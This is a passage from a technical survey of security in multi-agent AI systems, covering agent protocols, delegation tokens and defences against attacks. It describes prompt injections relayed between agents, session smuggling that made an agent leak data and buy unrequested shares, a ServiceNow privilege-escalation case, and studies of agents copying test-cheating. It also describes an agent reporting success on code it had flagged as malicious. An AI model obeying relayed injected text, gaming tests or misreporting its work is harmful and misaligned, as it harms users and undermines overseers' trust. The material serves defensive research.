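Encrypted and signed messages can still be lost or blocked. Acknowledging every message lets the sender detect a missing one, and serial numbers let the receiver detect a gap. The more important choice is what an agent does when no message arrives. If Operator deploys software unless Analyst objects, anyone who can block the objection can get the software deployed, whereas if Operator waits for Analyst's approval, blocking the approval delays deployment.

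Messages also go missing through ordinary faults. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client that disconnects and reconnects may miss some status messages, and nobody should rely on messages to deliver critical information. An attacker can block messages by flooding an agent with requests until it cannot process legitimate ones. The specification recommends a rate limit on every operation.

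### Finding the right agent

Under A2A, an agent can find another agent's card in its own configuration, in a registry, or at a standard web address on the other agent's domain. The card contains the address where messages are sent, so a false card can divert all of them. Mutual TLS may not help, since the impostor could have a valid certificate for its own address. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns of agents whose cards imitate the name or skills of a legitimate agent.

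A2A lets the provider of an agent sign its card. The provider removes the signature field, puts the card into a standard form, and signs the result. The client converts the card in the same way and checks the signature. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, software kits for A2A already include functions for signing and checking, so developers only have to connect them.

The client also needs to know whose key to trust. A card's signature may include the web address of the public key. If the client accepts any key it finds there, an impostor can sign a false card with their own key and pass the check. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore lets the operator decide which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when someone revokes a key.

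A controlled registry limits who can add or change entries and checks that whoever registers an agent is entitled to its name. A large company with agents from many suppliers probably needs one. The four-agent company needs no lookup if it writes each agent's address and public key into the other agents' harness configuration files. It then has to protect those files as carefully as it would a registry.

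### What A2A and MCP require

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website. The July 2026 version of MCP was still current in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). The table lists the main protections in each.

| Status | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Encryption in live use; authentication of every request; rejection of a message whose task and conversation identifiers conflict | Where a web-based server uses the standard's authorisation: a token with every request, and a check that the token is meant for that server |
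| Recommended or optional | Checking the other side's certificate; mutual TLS; signed agent cards; detection of duplicate messages; rate limits | Authorisation as a whole |
| Absent | A signature, nonce and expiry time for each message | A signature, nonce and expiry time for each message |

A2A's main weakness is that it only recommends that clients check the certificate of the agent they contact. A client that skips this check may be exchanging encrypted messages with an impostor. A2A also leaves duplicate detection to the developer. Every message has an identifier, but the receiving agent doesn't have to use it to detect repeats.

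A2A handles an agent's identity in the web request that carries a message, not in the message itself (Red Hat, 2025). This works as long as the message stays on the connection. Once Operator saves Builder's message to a log or forwards it to another agent, nothing in the text proves that Builder wrote it. A company that needs such proof has to add its own envelope, which A2A's extension fields allow.

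MCP makes authorisation optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A web-based server that supports authorisation should follow the standard's rules, while one that runs as a local program should take its credentials from the computer's environment. A server must reject any token issued for a different server and must not pass it on, which matters when one agent acts on another's behalf.

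The July 2026 version also forbids a client from presenting its credentials to any authorisation server other than the one that issued them. It removes sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent. A server that needs to remember something between calls issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool input. Since tool inputs pass through the model, the server should check that whoever presents a handle is entitled to use it. Clients should also give their name with each request, but the name is not proof of identity without a token.

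### Misuse of long sessions

In October 2025, Unit 42 described agent session smuggling, a technique that would remain possible even if every message had a valid signature. A2A allows long conversations in which both agents remember earlier exchanges. When one agent delegates a task, the other can ask questions before answering. A malicious agent can use this part of the conversation to make requests unrelated to the task.

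In two demonstrations by Unit 42, a financial assistant delegated a request for market news to a malicious research assistant. In the first, the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its tool descriptions and its user's earlier conversation. In the second, it bought ten shares the user had not asked for. In an ordinary chatbot, the user would probably have seen only the final news summary.

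According to Unit 42, any protocol that keeps a conversation going between agents that trust each other has this problem, and it is not a flaw in A2A. The evidence is thin, since Unit 42 gives no success rates and had not seen the technique used in a real attack. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as in the four-agent company.

Unit 42's strongest proposal is to have a person confirm any sensitive action through a separate channel that the model cannot influence. With this safeguard, the harness in the second demonstration would have paused the purchase and asked the user. Unit 42 also proposes comparing each message with the original request and ending the session if the conversation drifts. This would catch a sudden instruction to buy shares more easily than a plausible question about the user's portfolio. It also recommends showing users their agents'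 actions as they happen.

### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published one for AI agents on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its ten categories. The Agent Incident Registry, a catalogue of public reports about agents, uses the same categories and requires specific evidence for each one (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*). The descriptions below condense these evidence rules.

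| Code | Category | What a report must show |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's aims or actions |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a tool unsafely while staying within its permissions |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone abuses credentials, delegation or inherited authority |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A plugin, package, server or registry is hostile or compromised |
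| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text affects the agent's later work |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone injects, forges, replays, intercepts or alters a message in transit |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | A fault spreads beyond the place where it began |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies too heavily on wrong or deceptive output and acts on it |
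| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope |

Sotiropoulos and his co-authors write in their announcement that none of these risks is theoretical. They name a real case for six of the ten categories, but not for insecure inter-agent communication. For that category, they mention only forged messages that misdirected whole groups of agents.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* recommends much the same controls as those in the envelope: mutual authentication, signatures, nonces, a fixed protocol version, and controlled registries with signed agent cards.

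Security companies often define ASI07 more broadly than the Agent Incident Registry does. Palo Alto Networks includes a lack of "semantic validation", or checking whether a message's content makes sense. Aikido counts shared memory as a communication channel. The registry requires interference with a message in transit, so a false note in a shared database would belong under memory poisoning, and a false entry in a directory of agents would probably belong under the supply chain. A blocked message does not clearly fit the definition of ASI07.

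The stranger's email to the four-agent company also falls outside the narrow definition, because nobody interferes with a message between the agents. A low count of ASI07 incidents in the Agent Incident Registry would therefore be poor evidence that communication between agents is safe.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the sender's private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true or safe to act on. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a signed agent card likewise does not show that the agent is safe or reliable, and Unit 42 notes that it does not prevent an attacker from taking over a trusted agent.

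The controls in this section would therefore not stop the stranger who emailed the four-agent company asking for a customer's details. Reader's harness signs whatever Reader writes, including a summary that contains the stranger's request. If Analyst acts on the summary, its message to Operator has its own valid signature, a fresh nonce and the correct task, so it passes the checks in Operator's harness.

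## Deciding how far to trust what another agent says

Even when every message is signed, an outsider's claim can become a colleague's request as agents pass it on. Suppose a stranger emails the four-agent company, claims to be customer 4471, and asks for that customer's order history. The email comes from an address the company has never seen. The request could then travel as follows:

| Step | Message | What the recipient can verify |
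|---|---|---|
| Stranger to Reader | The writer claims to be customer 4471, has a new address and wants an order history | Almost nothing |
| Reader to Analyst | Customer 4471 has a new address and needs an order history | The message came from Reader |
| Analyst to Operator | Send the attached order history to customer 4471 at this address | The message came from Analyst |

Reader leaves out the word "claims", so the stranger's assertion reads as a fact. Analyst then turns the request into a task. Reader sees the unfamiliar address but cannot open the customer database to compare it with the one on file. Analyst can open the database, but Reader's summary already explains why the two addresses differ.

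This email is ordinary fraud and contains no prompt injection. With an injection, the stranger could also get Reader to request things that no customer would ask for. Either way, the stranger needs no access to the channels between agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the misled agent relays the harmful text through its normal interface.

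### Web pages that redirect a team

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested whether a web page could take over a whole team of agents. They ran two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and MetaGPT, with two OpenAI models and two Google models, and a third, Crew AI, with only the OpenAI models. A user asked the team to look at a page that led to a harmful program. Running the program would have given an outsider control of the user's computer.

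Averaged over the models, the teams ran the program in 45 to 64 percent of attempts, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 2 percent (MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 100 percent (one AutoGen arrangement with GPT-4o-mini). Older injections, designed to mislead a single agent, worked at most 1 percent of the time.

An orchestrator chooses the next step based on its sub-agents' reports of their progress and errors. The design flaw was that the orchestrator treated these reports as the sub-agents' own accounts of their work, even though text on a web page could shape them. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy problem, in which sub-agents pass on an outsider's request as if it were their own.

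GPT-4o shows the effect most clearly. It never ran the harmful code when a user asked directly, but teams built on it ran it in 58 to 90 percent of the web page tests. The Gemini models often complied with the direct request too, so their results are weaker evidence about trust between agents. In several Crew AI trials, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code. It still reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the program.

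### Obeying an agent and obeying a user

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested how 18 models responded to the same request to install malware from three sources. Seventeen complied when the request came from a user, and 15 when it was in a document that the agent retrieved. All 18 complied when another agent, which had read such a document, passed the request on. An earlier version of the study, which covered 17 models, found that 82 percent complied with another agent, and that figure still circulated in 2026.

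The 100 percent result shows only that every model obeyed another agent at least once. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if it complied once. A model that complied in only 10 percent of independent trials would have an 85 percent chance of being counted as vulnerable, since 1 − 0.9^18 is about 0.85.

The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the calling agent's instructions, so its obedience may be due as much to that role as to any general trust in other agents. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama refused the request when it appeared in a document but complied when an agent relayed it, the same pattern that Triedman and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

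### Tests on newer models

Both of those studies used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and combined eight models and three harnesses into 16 systems. In each task, an orchestrator could change files only through four subagents. One subagent had a risky goal, while the other three worked for the user and could contradict that subagent.

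When another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still followed it, or let the risky subagent carry out the work, in 72 percent of cases on average. With the OpenCode harness, the figure was 48.6 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol and 92 percent for Kimi-K3. These figures cover only runs in which a contradiction arrived, so they are not overall failure rates. When orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2 percent of tasks produced no contradicting evidence.

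The subagents' labels also mattered. Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9 percent of tasks when the labels truthfully showed which subagents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, and in 74.6 percent when the labels were reversed. A language model judged the runs, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with human experts' verdicts on a sample of 96.

### Instructions that copy themselves

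*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that injected instructions could spread through a team of agents much like a computer virus, by making each agent repeat them to the next.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found that newer models were harder to infect with ideas from other agents. They put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to spread an idea. The claim that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more easily. When the first agent could message only one other agent, the idea rarely spread beyond the second.

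A short warning in each agent's instructions made the agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. For the four-agent company, the single email that Reader relays is probably the greater danger, because it has to succeed only once at each step and does not have to copy itself.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also mislead each other when nobody is attacking them. An agent that runs out of context often writes a summary, and a fresh copy of the agent continues from it. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) checked such summaries against a record of what each agent was allowed to do. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval. The summary mentioned only the approval, and the next agent made the change in two of four runs.

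False approvals like this appeared in 0.1 percent of summaries from one model and 1.3 percent from another. When Chu replaced them with neutral text, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Both models were small and the tasks artificial, so the rates may not apply to the models that companies use. But an agent that hands over work thousands of times a day would produce some false approvals even at 0.1 percent.

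Agents also copy what they see other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told to report the faulty test and forbidden to write code just to pass it. Writing such code anyway counted as cheating.

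Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent.

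Cheating could spread without acceptance. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed every agent the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. After three further rounds, cheating reached 30 percent where honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12 percent where they posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

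The agents' behavior also depends on the model. Four-fifths of the agents, including all those behind the 94 and 44 percent figures, ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different ranking. They trained some agents to cheat and gave those agents' code to others as examples. After seeing ten examples of one type of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 percent. The models and cheats differed from Vaid's, so neither study supports a general rule about which company's models are safest. In one chain of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the justifications attached to the cheat became more common and more persuasive after the original cheater had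 left.

In all these coding experiments, the agents broke a rule while staying within their permissions. It is unknown whether they would as readily copy another agent that misused a customer database. Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would at least keep the automatic check from approving code that cheats.

### Comparing the defences

Agents that trust nothing from each other cannot divide work. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites research in which more trust between agents improved their success at tasks but also led them to expose more than they should. The defences below try to keep most of the benefit of trust.

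| Defence | What it stops | Cost in useful work | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message formats | Free-text instructions between agents | Unusual requests do not fit | A permitted value can be false |
| Labels for the origin of text | Some confusion between a user's instructions and outside text | Agents may ignore sound requests too | The model disregards the label or loses it in rewriting |
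| Filters | Recognisable injections | Some legitimate messages get blocked | A harmful request looks relevant, or the attacker tries again |
| A second agent as reviewer | Some of the first agent's mistakes | Delay; rejection of good work | The reviewer makes the same mistake or acts too late |
| Keeping outside text from the planner | New or altered steps in the plan | The team cannot adapt to what it reads | Outside text supplies false details for a planned step |

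With a fixed format, Reader fills in a form instead of writing a summary. Suppose the form takes a customer number and one of five request types, and the harness itself adds the sender's address. If the company has 10,000 customers, Reader can submit only 50,000 different combinations, and the company can decide in advance how to handle each type of request. The stranger can still get Reader to enter customer 4471 and "order history". But the form has no space for an explanation of the new address, and ordinary software can compare that address with the one on file.

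A customer whose problem fits none of the five types has to wait for a person. Adding a comments field would shorten the wait but bring back the original weakness. There is little direct evidence that fixed formats protect against attacks. In the interception tests described earlier, attacks never succeeded through the two ChatDev agents whose phase of work had a fixed goal and output, but the tests were not designed to isolate the format's effect.

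*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows why free text is risky even among honest agents. As a claim passed through five agents, fewer outputs matched the original and unsupported details built up. The paper proposes a structured record that stays with the claim and lists its origin, source, evidence, level of support and history. In the example of the stranger's email, such a record could show later agents that the new address came only from the email.

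Labels like these help only if something acts on them. When Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message, attacks succeeded only 5 percent less often. Combining the names with a symbol that marked all text from agents stopped every attack they tried. The symbol alone let 76 percent of attacks through once they adapted the attack to it. They warn that automatically generated attacks might defeat their labels.

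A label can also make an agent too trusting or too cautious. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* tested three models on claims they could not check, with and without a verified sender. In both cases, Claude Sonnet 5 never acted on a false claim, while Llama 4 Maverick acted on false claims 98.3 percent of the time. For Nemotron 3 Super, verification reduced action on false claims from 50 percent to zero, but it also reduced action on true claims by 56.7 percentage points, so the label made the model less willing to act without making it better at telling true claims from false ones.

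Mao and colleagues tried proving to the orchestrator that its subagents' identities were genuine. With the model Minimax-M3, this raised the score for harm at the end of the task in all three harnesses, including from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode. Hiding the identities improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses, and they consider it their most consistent defence. However, the final harm score rose slightly in two of the three harnesses, so better decisions during the task did not reliably lead to less damage.

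The harness can keep track of labels itself, so the model cannot ignore them. But to be safe, the harness has to treat everything Analyst writes after receiving a summary from Reader as affected by that summary. Within a few messages, nearly all the company's traffic would carry the label "outside text", unless Analyst started each task with an empty context.

Filters inspect messages and block those that look harmful. Some look for text resembling an instruction, while others ask a model whether the next step serves the user's original goal. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* that attacks got past the second type even when advanced models did the checking. One reason is that the checker sees only part of what is happening. Relevance to the goal is also a poor test of safety. A company that answers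 its mail should send customer 4471's order history if the request is genuine, so a filter strict enough to stop the stranger would also stop many real customers.

A second agent can review work before anyone uses it. In Mao and colleagues' tests, orchestrators adopted unsafe advice in 63.8 percent of tasks without an independent check and in 34.9 percent with one. When all four subagents responded, the risk spread in 13.4 percent of tasks if a correction came before the first action and in 56.5 percent if the correction came afterwards. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24 percent of cases when the correction came from its own model family, compared with 3.3 percent when it came from another family. A company that uses a reviewer should therefore probably run it on a different model family and make the other agents wait for its verdict.

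Requiring a check before any change increased the average time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds. In another harness, OpenClaw, the same requirement made six of eight measurements worse, probably because that harness seldom gave the orchestrator a safer answer to choose. Hu and colleagues found that review reduced the number of cheats in the delivered code, but reviewing agents sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

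Even an accurate reviewer may not stop bad work from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer judge 172 cheats, and it approved only one. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read them cheated. Removing rejected work from the record seems an obvious fix, but Vaid leaves testing it to future research.

In the most restrictive defence, the planning agent is given only the user's task and writes the full list of steps before any agent opens an email or web page. For incoming mail, the plan might have Reader extract the customer number, Analyst look up the order, and Operator reply to the address on file. The harness then follows the plan, so an email cannot add a step, such as deploying software. The email can still supply the wrong customer number, so a stranger could cause an unwanted message to be sent to a real customer but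 could not receive it.

A fixed plan makes the system less flexible. As Triedman and colleagues point out, much of the value of a multi-agent system comes from trying another approach when a step fails. With a fixed plan, a web page that has moved can end the task. ControlValve, the defence that Jha and colleagues propose, is less strict. It generates a map of which agents may call which others, along with rules for each call, and blocks anything that does not comply. This stops unexpected handovers, but only the rules can catch a harmful request that follows a permitted route, and the system generates those automatically too.

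### Several defences together

*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, which Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy presented at a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested four defences together on the six-agent system described earlier. The combination reduced the injections' overall success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. The paper's threat model sorts the 14 forms of injection by where they enter: three through user input, four through tool output, four through messages between agents, and three through manipulating the orchestrator.

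| Defence | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 91 percent fewer successful injections between agents |
| Cleaning text whenever it passes to an agent | 78 percent fewer successful injections through tool output |
| Only the tools each role needs | No remaining cases of privilege escalation |
| Detection of unusual message patterns | 84 percent of attempts to spread through the orchestrator caught |

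A signature alone would not stop an honest agent from relaying a harmful request, so the record of origin presumably contributed to the result in the first row. The risk remains considerable after the reduction in the second row. Injections through tool output originally succeeded in 43 percent of attempts, and a 78 percent reduction brings that to about 9.5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

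Real attackers also change their methods after a failure. Paul and Nandy put such attackers' success rate above 85 percent against leading defences that rely on one mechanism, so the 4.2 percent figure for a fixed set of 14 attacks is probably optimistic. According to the slides, every known approach gives up some trustworthiness, usefulness or speed.

Restricting tools, the only defence with a perfect score, does not depend on a model recognising a bad request. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* reports a similar result for a software check on the tool itself. When given claims of approval without valid proof, Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1 percent of trials and Llama in 54.2 percent, but the check blocked every request. The check could not detect a false claim that came with valid proof, so its protection depended on who was entitled to give approval.

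## Passing authority from one agent to another

A software check on approvals works only if the company has decided who may approve what. When one agent hands a task to another, the company also has to decide whose permissions apply. If Analyst asks Operator to email a customer's file to an address outside the company, the company could apply Analyst's permissions, Operator's permissions, or only the permissions that both hold.

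| Whose permissions apply | Permissions available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver's | Deploy software; send external email | Operator sends the file, whoever is behind the request |
| The requester's | Query the customer database; read the shared folder | The harness refuses, because Analyst may not send email |
| Only those both hold | None | The harness refuses this and every other request from Analyst |

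Under the rule that uses the receiver's permissions, Operator is a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler, and anyone who can influence Analyst can use Operator's email account. The other two rules block the stranger's request, but they also block requests from every genuine customer. Neither agent is allowed to both open customer records and send email, so checking the agents' own permissions cannot separate proper requests from improper ones.

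The company gets a better result by tracing the task back to the person who started it. Suppose that person is a support clerk who may read customer records, email customers and issue refunds. If all of the clerk's permissions apply, Operator can send the file, but it can also issue a refund. If only the permissions that the clerk and Operator share apply, Operator can only send the file, because the clerk may not deploy software and Operator may not issue refunds. If a stranger's email started the task, the task traces back to someone with no permissions, so the harness blocks it.

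### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support tickets, offers all three rules for its AI agents. According to its *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, an agent by default runs as a "dynamic user", with the permissions of whoever invoked it. Its builder can instead give it an "AI user", a fixed identity with its own roles, so that it can complete a task even for someone with fewer privileges. Role filtering limits a dynamic user to the invoker's roles that the builder has also approved.

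The security company AppOmni showed how the default can go wrong in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a finding The Hacker News (2025) reported in November. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello also created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and used that account to file a ticket containing a prompt injection.

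When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent recruited the second. The agents then took the contents of a ticket that the low-privileged user could not open and copied them into that user's own ticket. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed records out of the system.

Three defaults let the first agent recruit the stronger one. Both language models that customers could choose supported agent discovery, which finds another agent for a task the current one cannot complete. Agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable to the rest of its team.

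The harmful request came from the user who wrote the ticket, but the agents handled it with the permissions of the administrator who started the task. The platform correctly identified the administrator as the person using them, but it could not detect that part of the agents' work was for someone else.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system was working as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed, calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" rather than a bug in the AI. AppOmni's main advice is to require a person's approval whenever an agent uses a tool that changes records or sends email. Costello found that the attacks succeeded only when tools ran without such supervision. AppOmni also advises customers to put agents with different tasks in separate teams, and to leave off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised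 if any one of them does. It also recommends continuous monitoring, a service it sells. AppOmni shows that the attacks can work under these settings, but gives no success rates.

ServiceNow has since tightened another default so that newly activated systems do not run any agent that lacks an access list. Customers who upgrade an older system have to opt in. This change would not have stopped Costello's test, because an access list controls only who may start an agent, and an administrator started the agents in the test. Role filtering might have stopped it if the limits on the ticket-reading agent also applied to the agent it recruited. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance*, which covers the newest release, lists "Agent Role Inheritance" among the available controls.

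Longer chains of agents can also bypass a user's limits. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, from September 2025, explains that the platform checks each agent in a chain against the identity of the one directly before it. If a trainee is allowed to use an agent that runs as an AI user with elevated roles, and that agent calls another, the platform checks the elevated identity and the trainee's limits no longer apply. To keep those limits in force, the system has to carry them along the whole chain.

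### Tokens that only get narrower

A token is a piece of data that a program presents with a request to prove its authority. In many agent systems, the first agent receives a broad token and passes it to its sub-agents, so each can do everything the first can. Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow when an agent passes it on. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) applies the rule with a broker, a program outside the models that issues every token and checks every tool call.

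For example, customer 4471 phones the four-agent company at 10:00 and asks for a copy of last year's orders. The clerk who takes the call signs in and gives the task to Analyst. The broker issues Analyst a token that covers this task but none of the clerk's other permissions.

| Holder | Authority | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Read any customer's records; email any customer; issue refunds | While signed in |
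| Analyst | Read last year's orders for customer 4471; have one email sent to that customer's address on file | 10:00 to 10:20 |
| Operator | Send one email to that customer's address on file | 10:04 to 10:09 |

At 10:04 Analyst has the orders ready and asks the broker for a token for Operator. The broker checks that Analyst's token covers everything in the new one, since Analyst cannot pass on authority it lacks. Analyst's token must therefore cover the email, but Analyst cannot send the email itself because the email tool accepts requests only from Operator.

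The broker binds the new token to Operator by including Operator's identity in it. Whoever presents the token must prove that identity, for example with the private key that Operator's harness uses for mutual TLS. Someone who copies the token at 10:06 cannot use it from another machine, and it expires at 10:09.

Operator calls the email tool at 10:05. The enforcement point checks that the broker issued the token, that the token has not expired or been revoked, and that its holder is Operator. It then checks the action against the token's scope and looks up the customer's address itself. No model takes part in the decision. If the clerk had cancelled the task at 10:04, the broker would have revoked Analyst's token and every token derived from it, so the email would not have gone out.

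Suppose hostile text leads Analyst to request delivery to a different address. The broker refuses because Analyst's token doesn't authorize that address. If the text leads Operator to try to deploy software, the enforcement point refuses that too, even though Operator is allowed to deploy software for other tasks.

If a customer writes instead of phoning, the company's agents can't act on the request, because no employee has granted any authority for it. To let its agents answer mail without a clerk, the company needs a standing grant of authority, such as one that lets any customer have their own orders sent to the address on file.

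### OAuth token exchange and macaroons

OAuth is the usual standard for letting one program use another service on a person's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another. The program sends its current token to an authorisation server, names the service it needs to use, and receives a new token for that service. The new token may grant less access than the old one, but the standard does not require it to.

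Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. If Operator impersonates the clerk, the mail server cannot distinguish them, and its log shows the clerk as the sender. With delegation, the token names both the clerk and Operator, so an investigator can see who acted for whom. The token can also list earlier agents in the chain of delegation.

The standard leaves important parts to implementers. Revoking the original token does not automatically revoke tokens obtained in exchange for it, so in the example Operator could still send the email after the clerk cancelled. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and checking the list of agents over several exchanges. Their proposal is still a draft, as is McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Profile for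 Delegation* (2026), which addresses a similar gap in how tokens record who is acting for whom.

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built it on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work back from the code to the key. The service that issues the macaroon keeps a secret key K and computes

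s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "customer = 4471")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before 10:09")

Each code is the key for computing the next. Suppose Analyst's harness holds a macaroon with the customer restriction and the code s₁. To pass it on, the harness adds the time limit, computes s₂, and gives Operator the identifier, both restrictions and s₂. Operator can add more restrictions in the same way. It cannot remove the time limit, because that would require s₁, which it never received and cannot compute from s₂. When Operator presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain of codes from K and checks that the request meets every restriction.

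A restriction can also require fresh confirmation from another service, such as one that keeps a list of revoked grants. Macaroons take so little computation that a company can issue ones that last only seconds. But anyone who has a copy of a macaroon can use it, unless a restriction ties it to a particular holder. Also, only the service that knows K can verify it.

The holder of a macaroon also decides whether to add a restriction, so a misled agent that controls its own macaroon can hand over an unrestricted copy. The harness or a broker should therefore add the restrictions and keep the macaroon's codes away from the model.

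Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and designs with a list of requirements for delegation. Their ratings for these two are their own reading of the specifications:

| Requirement | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|
| Traces authority back to a person's grant | Yes | Yes |
| Can only narrow | Partly | Yes |
| Binds the token to one agent | No | Partly |
| Short life | Yes | Partly |
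| Revocation | No | Partly |
| Check outside the model | No | Yes |

The ratings are debatable. Birgisson and colleagues, for instance, consider macaroons excellent for revocation because they can expire quickly. But none of the nine met every requirement, so a company has to combine several.

### A passed-on credential and a narrowed one

Dantuluri and Sundi also examined the defaults of three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP's authorisation rules. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 MCP specification. The three frameworks had no built-in limits on delegated authority, although none is presented as an authorisation system. MCP did better, mainly because each token works for only one server, but it still has no rule that authority must narrow when one agent passes work to another.

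Systems in use may not meet even the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet in which more than 40 percent offered tools without any authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each authenticated users.

Dantuluri and Sundi measured the benefit of narrowing by generating 2,000 random delegation scenarios in a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. A compromised sub-agent that had received its parent's credential could perform all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With narrowed tokens, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

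The size of this contrast follows from the set-up, in which the researchers chose both the number of actions and the size of the tasks and used no language model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The more useful result is that what a sub-agent with a narrowed token can access depends on its task, not on the size of the system. If the company doubled the number of tools and resources, a passed-on credential would also give access to the new ones, but a token for one customer's orders would not.

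The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds for each decision, far less than a model takes to produce a request. In one test, though, a stolen token worked because the attacker could also present the sub-agent's identity. Binding a token to an agent therefore prevents its misuse only if the keys that prove the agent's identity are secure.

### Enforcement after an agent has failed

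Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested whether an enforcement point still works when the agent that approves actions is compromised (*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*). In their system, a Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, a Validator and finally an Executor, which can change a store of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

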